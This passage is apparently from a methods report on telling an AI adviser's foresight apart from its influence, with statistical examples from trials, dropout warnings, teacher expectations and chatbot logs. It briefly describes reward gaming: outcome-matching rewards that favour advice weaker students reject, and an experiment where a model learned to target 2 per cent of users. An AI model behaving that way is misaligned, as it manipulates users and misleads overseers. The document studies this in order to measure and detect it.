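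Suppose 25 per cent of students gain 20 points by complying, while another 5 per cent gain 20 points by defying advice that was wrong for them. The overall success rate rises by 6 points and the match rate by 20, so the formula again gives 30 points. No group gained more than 20, but the formula credits the adviser with the good judgement of students who rejected its advice. Cui, Kédagni and Wu (2024), in *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance*, derive a range of possible effects that is valid if at least one of monotonicity and the exclusion restriction holds.

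McLaughlin and Spiess note that people's response to a recommendation depends on the whole pattern of recommendations and on how the system presents them. If an assistant rarely recommends dropping a course, students may take it more seriously when it does. Further training can therefore change who complies, so even a sound estimate from last term may not apply to this term's version.

### What non-followers can reveal

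People who do not follow the advice are useful for checking what the assistant predicted about the option it advised against. If the assistant warns students that they will fail a course unless they drop it, only those who stay find out whether the warning was right.

Suppose the assistant tells 200 students to drop a course and estimates that each has a 30 per cent chance of passing if they stay. Eighty stay, and 44 of them (55 per cent) pass. The assistant may have overstated the risk of failing, or these 80 may have ignored the warning because they knew they were better prepared than it had estimated.

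Sealed forecasts can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose identical warnings are kept sealed for another 200 comparable students, of whom 140 stay and 49 of those (35 per cent) pass. If nobody defies the advice, about 80 of the 140 would have stayed even after reading the warning. If the warning doesn't affect how well they study, 44 of those 80 pass. That leaves 5 passes among the 60 students whom the warning would have persuaded to drop. The assistant's forecast was close to the pass rate for students who stayed without reading it, and the warning would have spared 55 of the 60 a failed course.

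If 77 of the 140 had passed instead, the same subtraction would give 33 passes among those 60 students. The forecast would have been far too pessimistic, and more than half of the students the warning persuaded to drop the course would have passed if they had stayed. The followers' records would look the same in both cases, because all the followers dropped the course.

Scoring only followers tends to inflate the assistant's accuracy, though a developer might still object that it is unfair to judge advice by people who ignored it. In the 600-follower example, suppose the assistant told all 1,000 students that following its recommendation would give them a 70 per cent chance of completing their credits, and 70 per cent of the followers completed them. Its forecasts would look perfect among followers. But if only half of the non-followers would have succeeded by following the recommendation,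 the correct average forecast for all 1,000 students would be 62 per cent.

Using that score as a training reward would also favour advice that weaker students reject. If 100 of the 600 followers, each with a 40 per cent chance of success, gave up on the recommendation because it was too demanding, the success rate among followers would rise from 70 to 76 per cent, and the assistant's reward would increase without anyone being helped.

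### Self-reports and missing outcomes

Records of who followed advice are often unreliable. Clinicians in the Coronary Drug Project inspected patients' pill bottles, but researchers studying advice often have to ask participants whether they followed it, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its trial of AI advice. Participants who did well may remember following good advice, and those who did badly may prefer to say they ignored it.

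Suppose that in the 600-follower example, a quarter of the successful non-followers say they followed the recommendation, and a quarter of the unsuccessful followers say they didn't. The success rate becomes 77 per cent among reported followers and 30 per cent among reported non-followers. The gap grows from 30 points to almost 48, although the number of reported followers hardly changes. These errors do not change the intention-to-treat effect if the university takes students' results from its own records, because that calculation doesn't use students' reports of whether they followed the recommendation.

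The date on which researchers record who followed the advice also matters. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* compares two studies of the same placebo patients. In the study that used only the first year, 16 per cent were classed as taking less than 80 per cent of their pills, compared with 23 per cent in the study that used the whole follow-up period. Later measurements can include people who stopped because their health got worse. Similarly, a student who stays on a course as advised, falls behind and withdraws in week ten is a follower on the day of the deadline but may look like a non-follower at the end of term. Counting such students as non-followers removes failures from the followers' record, so the university should choose in advance a date that falls before results can affect who counts as a follower.

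Missing outcomes can bias even a randomised comparison. Suppose the university measures success with a survey that all followers answer but only half of the non-followers do, whether or not they succeeded. The advised group's success rate then appears to be 62.5 per cent instead of 58. If everyone in the withheld group answers, the advice seems to add 10.5 points instead of 6.

The university can check how much the missing answers matter by considering the extremes. If all 200 missing students had failed, the advised group's success rate would be 50 per cent, and if all had succeeded, it would be 70 per cent. The withheld group's rate was 52 per cent, so the effect could be anything from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 18. Students who ignored the advice may have little interest in answering a survey about it, which is another reason to rely on the registrar's records.

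## Evidence from records and natural experiments

Most advisers go into use without a trial, so often the only evidence is a log of their predictions and a record of what happened next. Finding that the predictions stayed accurate once people began acting on them doesn't rule out strong influence, or even serious harm.

### Accurate models that do harm

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that using a prediction model to decide treatment can harm patients, even though the model ranks them more accurately afterwards. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because the side effects are severe. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. The hospital then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best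 predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing tumours, but it raises the number of patients with fast-growing tumours who survive six months from 30 to 50.

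| | Everyone is treated | Only slow-growing tumours are treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: survive | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: survive | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new policy causes the deaths of 20 patients for whom the model had already predicted poor outcomes, which raises the AUROC, the ranking measure from the silent trials (with ties counted as half). Someone monitoring only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

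Influence can also make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose a model flags 100 of 200 patients as high-risk, and without treatment 30 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would have a heart attack. Doctors treat the flagged patients and halve their heart attacks to 15. The model's AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If the hospital then withdrew the model for poor performance, heart attacks would rise again.

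In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, the direction of the change in AUROC still indicates whether the model helped or harmed patients. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good predicted survival, a rise means harm and a fall means benefit. If it used to treat nobody, the meanings are reversed. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so few real systems fit it exactly. In the researchers' simulations, though, some harmful models rose in accuracy without extreme treatment effects.

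Their second result is that if a model is calibrated on the old records and still calibrated once it guides treatment, then either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients whose outcomes the change did not affect. The radiotherapy model fails this test, because it predicted 50 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 30 per cent now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which passes is useless for treatment decisions. But passing also suggests that an adviser's predictions did not change the outcomes, and so that its accuracy does not come from influence.

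With more than one feature, however, opposite effects can cancel. An assistant might give two equal-sized groups of students the same 50 per cent chance of staying, and its advice might raise one group's chance to 60 per cent and lower the other's to 40. Its forecasts would still be calibrated, even though its advice changed every student's chances. Comparing records from before and after deployment also mixes the model's effect with the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a new fee or an easier syllabus. For this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise which clinicians get access.

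### What a log can reveal

A university might hope to learn more from individual cases, for which it has the student's record, the forecast the assistant showed, and the student's choice. Suppose the assistant calculates its forecast *F* from the number of missed assignments, *m*, by the rule *F* = 100 − 10*m*, and the forecasts come true on average. At least three explanations would fit this result.

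| Explanation | Percentage who stay | Effect of showing a forecast 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast has no effect | 100 − 10*m* | None |
| The forecast does everything | *F* | 10 points |
| Both matter | 40 − 4*m* + 0.6*F* | 6 points |

Substituting the rule for *F* turns all three formulas into 100 − 10*m*. More records would not help tell them apart, because students with the same number of missed assignments always saw the same forecast. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved the general result that when recorded features fully determine a prediction, one cannot separate its effect from theirs without further assumptions.

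They also showed the danger of ignoring the problem. Using American census data with an artificial effect of predictions on outcomes, they fitted a model to 200,000 records that included each person's features and prediction. The model attributed the outcomes entirely to the predictions. When they switched to a different predictor, the model made larger errors than one fitted without the predictions.

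Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three properties of a system that can make the effect recoverable. One is randomness in the predictions, whether engineers add it to measure the effect or the system already has it for another reason, such as protecting privacy. Analysts can then use the log to learn what happens under a given prediction, but only for people who had some chance of receiving it.

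A second condition is that the predictor is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose the assistant's rule is the curve *F* = 100 − *m*², while the direct effect of missed assignments on staying is a straight line. If the data follow 100 − 4*m* − 0.6*m*², the curved part can only have come through the forecast, so each extra point of forecast must raise the chance of staying by 0.6 points. This method needs no randomness, but it depends entirely on the direct effect being a straight line. If each missed assignment discourages students more than the last, the same curve could appear with no influence at all. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that modern models are usually complex enough to meet the condition, but nobody can confirm from the log that the real process is simpler.

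The third property is that predictions come in a few categories, so two people who barely differ can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. If outcomes jump at that boundary while everything else changes smoothly, the category is the likely cause.

All of this requires the log to contain the predictions, which datasets rarely include. The log must also contain all the information the predictor used. If the assistant reads a student's despairing message but the university keeps only grades, two students with identical grades may get different forecasts for a reason that also affects whether they stay, and the difference in forecasts would wrongly appear random. The method also assumes that one student's forecast doesn't affect another student.

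### Students on either side of a cut-off

Wisconsin's public schools provide a large example of the third property. From 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state ran a Dropout Early Warning System that estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time. Schools saw the estimate and a label of low, moderate or high risk, and the state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first.

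Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 pupils whose outcomes were known. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 83 per cent of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk pupils. The AUROC was 0.80. The labels were therefore quite accurate, but because schools had acted on them, they could in principle have caused the outcomes they predicted, for example if teachers gave up on pupils marked as likely failures.

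The system calculated a range of about 3 percentage points either side of each estimate. It labelled a pupil high-risk if the whole range was below 78.5 per cent and low-risk if the whole range was above it. A pupil with an estimate of 75.4 per cent thus got a different label from one with 75.6, though they had almost the same prospects. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, fitting a line to the graduation rates on each side of the boundary and measuring the gap between the two lines at the boundary.

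| Change of label | Effect on graduating on time | 95 per cent confidence interval | Pupils near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

Perdomo and colleagues hoped for a positive effect, because a warning that brings help should be what they call a "self-negating" prophecy. The data are consistent with a positive effect or with none. They are more informative about the fear that labels confirm themselves. That would produce a negative effect, and the interval for the high-risk label excludes a loss of more than about 2 points. Near the cutoff for that label, the label explains little of the difference between pupils who graduate and pupils who don't. If the label helped at all, the system's foresight was better than its record suggests.

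The estimate covers fewer than 1 per cent of the pupils, all within one percentage point of the boundary, so it does not show what a high-risk label does to a pupil with a 40 per cent chance of graduating. It also does not measure the effect of having the system at all, because pupils on both sides of the boundary had a label and a visible score. For that effect, Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools, where adopting a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence within a year and changed none of the other outcomes measured.

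An adviser can also have foresight about a population without much insight into individuals. In Wisconsin, schools and districts differed so much that their characteristics alone could identify a group of pupils at least as suitable for help as the group identified by individual predictions. Within the same school environment, test scores and other individual details were only weakly related to graduation. A student assistant could likewise beat chance by relying on which courses have high dropout rates. The university would have to calculate chance agreement separately for each course to find out whether the assistant's predictions reflect insight into individual students.

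The design also works for the student assistant if the assistant recommends "drop" whenever a student's estimated chance of success falls below a fixed cutoff. Suppose 35 per cent of students just below the cutoff stay on their course, compared with 65 per cent of those just above it. The two groups have almost the same estimated chance of success, so nearly all of the 30-point difference comes from the assistant's influence. That conclusion would fail if the university used the same cutoff for something else, such as deciding when to email a tutor. A conversational assistant may also have no fixed cutoff, or none that anyone records.

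### Teachers' expectations

Teachers forecast how their pupils will do and then spend a year teaching them, so their position is similar to the student assistant's. In a 1968 experiment, Rosenthal and Jacobson falsely told teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, were promising, and this appeared to have a large effect on pupils' IQ scores. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, reports that five of the pupils named as promising had implausible results, including rises from 17 to 110 and from 113 to 211. Without those five, the difference between the pupils named as promising and the others disappeared.

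Only about a third of later experiments found a significant effect. Critics took this as failure, but defenders took it as success because chance alone would produce about one in twenty. In 1978, Rosenthal and Donald Rubin pooled the first 345 studies of expectancy effects and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.30. By then few could doubt that false expectations are sometimes self-fulfilling, but experimenters had planted the expectations in these studies, whereas real teachers base theirs mainly on pupils' earlier work.

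Researchers study real expectations by measuring what teachers expect early in the year and how pupils perform at the end. They then adjust for earlier achievement, social background and sometimes motivation. They attribute whatever the expectation still predicts to self-fulfilment and call the rest accuracy, which corresponds to foresight. If the correlation between expectation and final score is 0.60 and the adjusted effect, also in standard deviations, is 0.15, a quarter of the teacher's predictive success would count as self-fulfilling.

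Jussim reports that the adjusted effects of teachers' expectations are typically between 0.1 and 0.2, and that accuracy accounts for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and achievement. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, reach the similar but more cautious conclusion that expectations may predict outcomes more through accuracy than through self-fulfilment.

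The split depends on what researchers can adjust for, and it can be wrong in either direction. A teacher may notice that a child has started reading at home, which no file records. If the child then improves, the method counts the teacher's good observation as influence. A pupil's earlier marks may also be low partly because last year's teacher expected little. Adjusting for those marks counts the effect of last year's expectations as accuracy this year. The three-quarters figure is therefore a reasonable summary of many studies, but not as good a measurement as one from a withheld group.

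Teachers' expectations predict the grades they award more strongly than they predict standardised test scores. For grades, Jussim attributes only about half of the predictive success to accuracy, because teachers who expect good work also tend to mark it generously. Expectations also influenced pupils more in the first, second and seventh grades, when many were in an unfamiliar setting, and among pupils from stigmatised groups. New students asking an assistant about their first difficult course may also be more easily influenced.

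Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, followed individual children in North Carolina as they moved between more and less optimistic teachers, rather than relying on adjustments alone. Teachers rated each pupil's mastery on a four-level scale just after the state test, before seeing the results. Optimistic teachers were those who consistently rated pupils higher than others rated similar pupils. Hill and Jones calculated each teacher's optimism from other years, so that current pupils could not affect it.

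A one-level increase in a pupil's rating due to the teacher's general optimism raised test scores by about 0.07 standard deviations. The tests were multiple-choice and teachers did not mark them, so generous marking cannot explain the gain. As a check, Hill and Jones tested whether the optimism of pupils' future teachers affected current scores, and found no effect. The gains generally did not last into later years. Optimistic teachers may also differ in other ways, such as setting harder work, although that could be one way expectations take effect.

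The same comparison would work when a developer updates an assistant. If the new version is more likely than the old one to recommend staying to students with similar records, students who happen to ask after the update are like pupils with an optimistic teacher. Comparing them with students who asked shortly before would measure the effect of the change, if the update altered little else and did not coincide with the deadline.

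### Prices that rise and fall back

How long a price change lasts offers a test of whether a stock tip reflected foresight or influence. If a tipster recommends a share and its price jumps the next morning, the tip may have contained information about the company, or its audience may have rushed to buy. A jump caused by the audience's buying should fade once the rush ends and other investors sell at the inflated price, while one caused by information should last.

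Barber and Loeffler (1993), in *The "Dartboard" Column*, studied analysts' picks in a monthly *Wall Street Journal* column. In the two days after publication, the shares rose by an average of 4 per cent more than would otherwise be expected, and trading volume doubled. Part of that gain disappeared within 25 trading days, and Barber and Loeffler concluded that both naive buying and real information contributed to the rise. For example, if a share worth $100 rose to $104 and then settled at $101, $1 of the rise would count as information and $3 as naive buying.

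The column also printed stocks chosen by throwing darts. Dart throws reflect no information about companies, so any rise these stocks got from appearing in print would come from influence alone. *The Performance of Stocks* (Liang, Ramchander and Sharma, 1995) compared the dart picks with the professionals' picks, which earned significant abnormal returns on the day of publication and the day after.

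The pattern was even clearer for Jim Cramer's recommendations on the American television programme *Mad Money*. Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009), in *Market Madness?*, found average overnight gains of over 3 per cent beyond normal movements, and 6.7 per cent for the smallest companies. The gains were larger when more wealthy households were watching, but the number of low-income viewers made no difference. This is strong evidence of influence, because the quality of a tip does not depend on how many wealthy people are watching. According to the published version of *Market Madness?*, the gains reversed over the next few months, most sharply for small, hard-to-trade shares.

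A tipster scored on the next morning's price would therefore have an impressive record, much of it due to buying that the tips themselves prompted. Scoring the same tips after six months would remove most of the credit for this temporary buying pressure. This suggests that a simple way to improve outcome-matching rewards is to wait longer before giving them.

The improvement works only where outcomes can return to where they would have been without the advice. A share price can fall back, but a student who has dropped a course after the deadline usually can't rejoin it, so the effect of bad advice would last as long as the effect of good information. Damage in markets can also be permanent. In Merton's example, the rumour destroyed the bank, which did not recover after the panic. A fading effect is therefore good evidence of influence, but a lasting one may come from information or from influence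 that permanently changed the outcome. Fading doesn't prove that the influence was bad, either, since the higher test scores in North Carolina were real while they lasted.

For some advice, a university could look for reversals. If the assistant persuades students to change their degree subject, the university could check how many change back within a year, and whether they do so more often than students who switched without the assistant's encouragement. Students who seek advice may be less settled to begin with, so the university would need to compare students who had been equally uncertain before switching.

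### Reading chatbot logs

Conversation logs often lack the outcome. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 317 historical conversations from a commercial database and found 67 in which a user was looking for something to buy, most often a hotel room. The assistant suggested options, places to buy or a conditional preference in 52 of them, but the user sent another message about the same purchase in only 18.

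Those users sent 47 more messages, asking about prices, cancellation terms and alternatives. None said they had bought anything, would buy anything or had given up on buying. One rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away, but might still have booked somewhere else.

Tannenbaum codes a missing reply as unobserved, because someone who books the recommended hotel has no more reason to report back than someone who forgets the trip. Treating silence as refusal would imply that the assistant never persuaded anyone, and treating it as satisfaction could credit the assistant with up to 49 successes, but neither conclusion has any support. Even a recorded purchase would not show whether the user had already chosen that hotel.

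The sample is small and unrepresentative, a single AI system labelled it without human validation, and Tannenbaum works for the database's owner, a company that sells brands information about their visibility in AI answers. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how people shop, but the point about silence does not depend on them.

Counting only the users who reply would bias the match rate if users who follow the advice reply at a different rate from those who don't. A developer who used replies as the training reward would also teach the assistant to influence which users reply.

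Surveys do not show how often a conversation with a chatbot leads to a purchase. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which 57.5 per cent of American adults who use AI at least occasionally had at some time bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same proportion had decided against a purchase because of one. These figures are shares of people rather than of conversations. If each conversation independently had a chance *q* of leading to a purchase, the chance of at least one purchase in *m* conversations would be 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. With 20 conversations per person, a *q* of about 4 per cent would produce the survey's figure.

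The student assistant is easier to study this way because the registrar records every student's choice, whether or not the student returns to the chat. If the university links those records to complete logs, it can also use the randomness in the assistant's replies. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question and student record may produce "stay" on one run and "drop" on another. The university could rerun the assistant many times on each stored first message to estimate how likely each recommendation was, then compare students who had the same chance of being told "stay" but received different recommendations.

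This works only if the university has kept the exact version of the model and everything it read, and only for students who could have received either recommendation. If the assistant answers "drop" in all 100 reruns for a student who has missed every class, the log contains no evidence about what such a student would do after reading "stay". The logs also can be used only to compare one piece of advice with another, not with no advice, because every student in them received some.

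An outage can supply the missing comparison. Students who tried to ask while the service was down got no advice, and if the university stored their questions, it can generate the recommendations afterwards without showing them to anyone. Those recommendations are sealed advice, and their match rate estimates H0. This requires the timing of the outage to be unrelated to which students were asking. If the server failed under heavy traffic on the last evening before the deadline, for example, the outage would mainly affect the most undecided students.

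## How many cases a test needs and what averages hide

An outage might leave a university with 50 sealed recommendations to compare with 50 that students read. This comparison would usually detect influence that changed the match rate by 28 percentage points, but it would miss a 10-point change about five times in six. The university therefore has to work out how many cases it needs to detect an effect of a given size before it chooses a design.

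### Assigning predictions at random

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) did this for outcome performativity when a prediction has only two possible values. The method gives each person one of the two predictions at random, regardless of what is known about them. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would explain. Developers can run the test before training a model because it needs only random predictions and a record of the outcomes.

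Suppose a share α₀ of students stay on a course after reading "drop", and a share α₁ stay after reading "stay". In the simplest case, where everyone responds to a prediction in the same way, the number of students needed in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

The chi-squared statistic has to reach 3.841 for a result to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of students needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

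If 50 per cent of students stay after reading "drop" and 52 per cent stay after reading "stay", the formula gives about 4,800 students per group. The standard error is then about 1.02 points, so an observed difference must be at least 2 points to be significant. The university would detect the influence only about half the time, because the true difference is also 2 points and chance would push the observed difference below that in about half of tests.

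Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that exists. The true effect then has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, according to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Replacing 3.841 in the formula with 2.8² gives about 9,800 students per group.

A trial that is too small also exaggerates the effects it finds, because only the larger estimates reach statistical significance. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) simulated this in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* and found that significant results overstated the true effect by 41 per cent on average at 50 per cent power, and by 13 per cent at 80 per cent power. With 4,800 students per group, a university that found a significant effect would on average report an effect of 2.8 points when the true effect was 2.

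Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations of α₀ and α₁ that require more cases than the tester has. The table shows where these regions begin under their formula for outcomes near 50 per cent, and what 80 per cent power would require.

| Cases per group | Effect detected half the time | Effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
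| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

Random assignment still did better in the simulations than an earlier method, which tracks changes in a model's true positive rate after release. Only wrong predictions affected outcomes there, so an accurate model produced few cases in which its influence could show. A coin toss produced many more because it is often wrong.

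The case study used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues published the records with *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020). For a week in 2019, the shop placed some of its recommended items at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Strictly speaking, this tests whether placement affects clicks, but the statistics are the same.

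Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks for men's items (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men's items was tiny, with a phi coefficient of 0.004 (1 is a perfect association). Since about 0.5 per cent of the men's recommendations led to a click, this amounts to about 6 extra clicks per 10,000 recommendations. Gower-Winter and Krempl then drew random samples of different sizes from the men's records, 1,000 of each size. The test detected the effect in 5 per cent of the samples of 1,000 cases, which is no better than the rate of false alarms. It detected the effect in 9 per cent of the samples of 10,000 and 52 per cent of the samples of 100,000. These rates measure how often a sample reproduced the result from the full records, which could itself be partly due to chance.

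Detection at 1,000 cases rose to 23 per cent when Gower-Winter and Krempl discarded enough non-clicks to make clicks half of the data. This would not save a university much, because the 500 clicks in such a sample take about 98,000 recommendations to collect. (Gower-Winter and Krempl put the click rate at 0.05 per cent, but that would have left them too few clicks for these samples. Saito and colleagues' figure is 0.51 per cent.)

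### A small average can hide strong influence

A difference of 2 points can still be worrying, because an assistant with complete control over 2 per cent of its users would produce an average effect no larger than that. Suppose 2 per cent of students do whatever the assistant recommends and the rest ignore it. All of the 2 per cent stay after reading "stay" and none do after reading "drop", so the share who stay differs by 2 points between the two groups. The worry is realistic, since in one training experiment a model learned to target 2 per cent of its simulated users.

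Such influence is even harder to detect by comparing advised students with students whose recommendations were withheld. If the 2 per cent whom the adviser controls would have matched half of their sealed recommendations anyway, controlling them raises the overall match rate by only 1 percentage point. Detecting that difference with 80 per cent power takes about 39,000 students per group.

Weak influence on many people also produces small averages. *Close Enough?* (2022) analysed 1,673 randomised advertising experiments. Most effects were below 1 percentage point, though a few were as high as 13. Personal advice may be more persuasive than an advertisement, but a university would be unwise to assume a large influence when planning a trial.

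### Effects that cancel

Advice can influence students even when its average effect is exactly zero, because some may follow it while others defy it. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website where each version of a page gets clicks from half of the users who see it. The choice of version might affect nobody, or it might affect everybody, with half of users clicking only on the old version and half only on the new one.

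Facts about the users can narrow the range, as in Kuroki's method. Suppose half of the students passed a mid-term test and half failed, and the university assigns "stay" and "drop" at random.

| | Stay after reading "stay" | Stay after reading "drop" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| Failed the test | 10% | 30% | −20 points |
| All students | 50% | 50% | 0 |

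From the bottom row alone, the share of defiers, students who would do the opposite of whatever they read, could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. Kallus's method uses the other two rows to limit it to between 10 and 20 per cent. Among students who failed the test, reading "stay" lowers the share who stay by 20 points, so at least 20 per cent of them are defiers, or 10 per cent of all students. The upper limit follows because defiers leave after reading "stay" and stay after reading "drop", so they can't outnumber the students who do either. Only 10 per cent of those who passed leave after reading "stay", and only 30 per cent of those who failed stay after reading "drop", which averages to 20 per cent. Because the overall effect is zero, there are as many followers as defiers, so the advice determines what 20 to 40 per cent of the students do.

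These subgroup figures are also averages. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out that they cannot show which individuals an intervention harmed, because some people within each subgroup may change in the opposite direction from the rest.

Gower-Winter and Krempl's test assumes that influence is uniform, and they acknowledge that when it isn't, the test can't show that influence is absent. A significant result would still be evidence of influence. Like the swapped-advice trial, the test also misses any effect that "stay" and "drop" share, which only a group given no advice would reveal.

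### Looking for the people affected

One remedy is to name, before the trial begins, the subgroups most likely to differ. In the mid-term example, about 120 students in total would give 80 per cent power to detect the 40-point gap between the two subgroups' effects. That gap would not show up in the overall average, however many students took part. Naming subgroups also makes concentrated influence easier to find. If the 2 per cent of students whom the assistant controls are all among the 10 per cent who use it most, the effect on those heavy users is 20 points. Each group then needs about 98 heavy users, who could come from about 980 students instead of 9,800.

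The saving depends on guessing the right subgroup, and smaller differences between subgroups take more cases to detect. As *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* explains, the estimated difference between the effects in two equal-sized subgroups has twice the standard error of the estimated overall effect. If that difference is half as large as the overall effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many cases as detecting the overall effect. If the two are equally large, it takes 4 times as many. A trial with 80 per cent power to detect an overall effect has only 10 per cent power to detect a subgroup difference half as large. In Jaksic and colleagues' simulations, statistically significant results at that power exaggerated the true value almost threefold.

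Testing more subgroups increases the chance of finding one that the advice affects, but also the chance of a false alarm. With 20 subgroups and the usual 5 per cent threshold, an average of one will appear significant even if the advice affects nobody. Dividing the threshold by 20 prevents most of these errors but nearly doubles the number of cases needed in each subgroup.

Repeated random assignment can identify the individuals whom advice affects without any guess about who they are. Suppose a university gives 1,000 students ten recommendations each about minor choices, such as which of two equally useful exercises to do first, and picks each recommendation by coin toss. Suppose also that 20 of the students always obey and the other 980 ignore the advice. A student who ignores the advice has an even chance of matching each recommendation and a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. About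 one of the 980 will therefore match all ten, along with the 20 who always obey. A student who always defied the advice would match none, so followers and defiers would not cancel out as they do in an average. The university would need many more repetitions to identify students whom the advice sways only occasionally.

Medical researchers use the same idea in "n-of-1" trials, which repeatedly randomise a single patient between treatments, usually over four to six periods. *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects* recommends them for chronic conditions whose treatments act and wear off quickly. *Response heterogeneity* cautions that repeated designs are rare because they are long and costly, and that the effects of some treatments, such as psychological therapies, may not wear off between periods. Advice probably has the same problem, since a student may remember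 last week's arguments. A decision to leave university is also hard to repeat, and a student who follows the assistant's advice about exercises might not follow its advice about leaving.

### Getting more from each case

Testers can make this kind of trial more precise by subtracting the part of each outcome that earlier data predict, as they can when they add noise to predictions. The variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the earlier and later results (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*). With a correlation of 0.5, the number of students needed per group falls from 9,800 to 7,350, and with 0.8 it falls to about 3,500. In simulations of 12 outcomes from eight medical studies, adjustment raised power from 80 per cent to a median of 92.6 per cent, although for one outcome it reached only 80.6 per cent (Kahan, Jairath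 and colleagues, 2014, *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials*).

A student deciding for the first time whether to drop a course has no earlier decision to adjust for. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many experiments lack earlier data or have only data unrelated to the outcome. Data collected after students have read the advice are often more closely related to the outcome, but *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (Lin, 2024) warns that using them carelessly can bias the result. If reading "drop" makes students skip lectures and then leave, adjusting for attendance would remove part of the influence that the university wants to measure. Adjustment also makes the estimate of the average more precise without changing the average, so it cannot reveal effects that cancel out.

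Assigning whole halls of residence to limit the spread of advice increases the number of students needed. If each hall has *m* students and the outcomes of students in the same hall have correlation ρ, the usual correction multiplies the number needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 50 students per hall and a correlation of only 0.02, the number needed per group rises from 9,800 to about 19,400, or 388 halls. Few universities have that many halls, so a trial of this kind would need several universities or could detect only larger effects.

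### Rare and delayed outcomes

The most serious outcomes are often rare, which makes them harder to study. A rise from 50 to 52 per cent is a relative increase of 4 per cent. Detecting the same relative increase in an outcome that affects 1 per cent of students, such as leaving university altogether, would take about 990,000 students per group for 80 per cent power. Even if advice raised the rate by half, from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the university would need about 7,700 students per group.

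When events are rare, recruiting people at higher risk can help more than covariate adjustment, according to *More efficient and inclusive time-to-event trials with covariate adjustment*, a simulation study of cancer trials. Suppose 10 per cent of students on academic probation leave university, and advice raises this to 15 per cent. A trial would need about 690 such students per group to detect this increase. But the result might not apply to other students, and the trial would expose the most vulnerable students to advice that may harm them.

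When outcomes are delayed, the university must choose between waiting for them and using the results it has so far. Gower-Winter and Krempl leave this problem for future work. Early results can mislead even when the groups are comparable. If "drop" persuades students to leave in week two who would otherwise have left in week six, a test in week four will show a large effect on enrolment that disappears by the end of term.

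*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on these platforms last from three days to three months, so companies usually predict later effects from early measurements. The participants agreed that effects rarely change direction over time, but the paper gives some exceptions. In one, Facebook switched off measures against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

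An early measurement can agree with later results most of the time and still miss many real effects. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared predictions based on 14 days of data with effects measured at 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments. The conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time, but the early predictions identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that had a significant benefit at 63 days. High overall agreement is easy to get when most changes have no detectable effect at either date.

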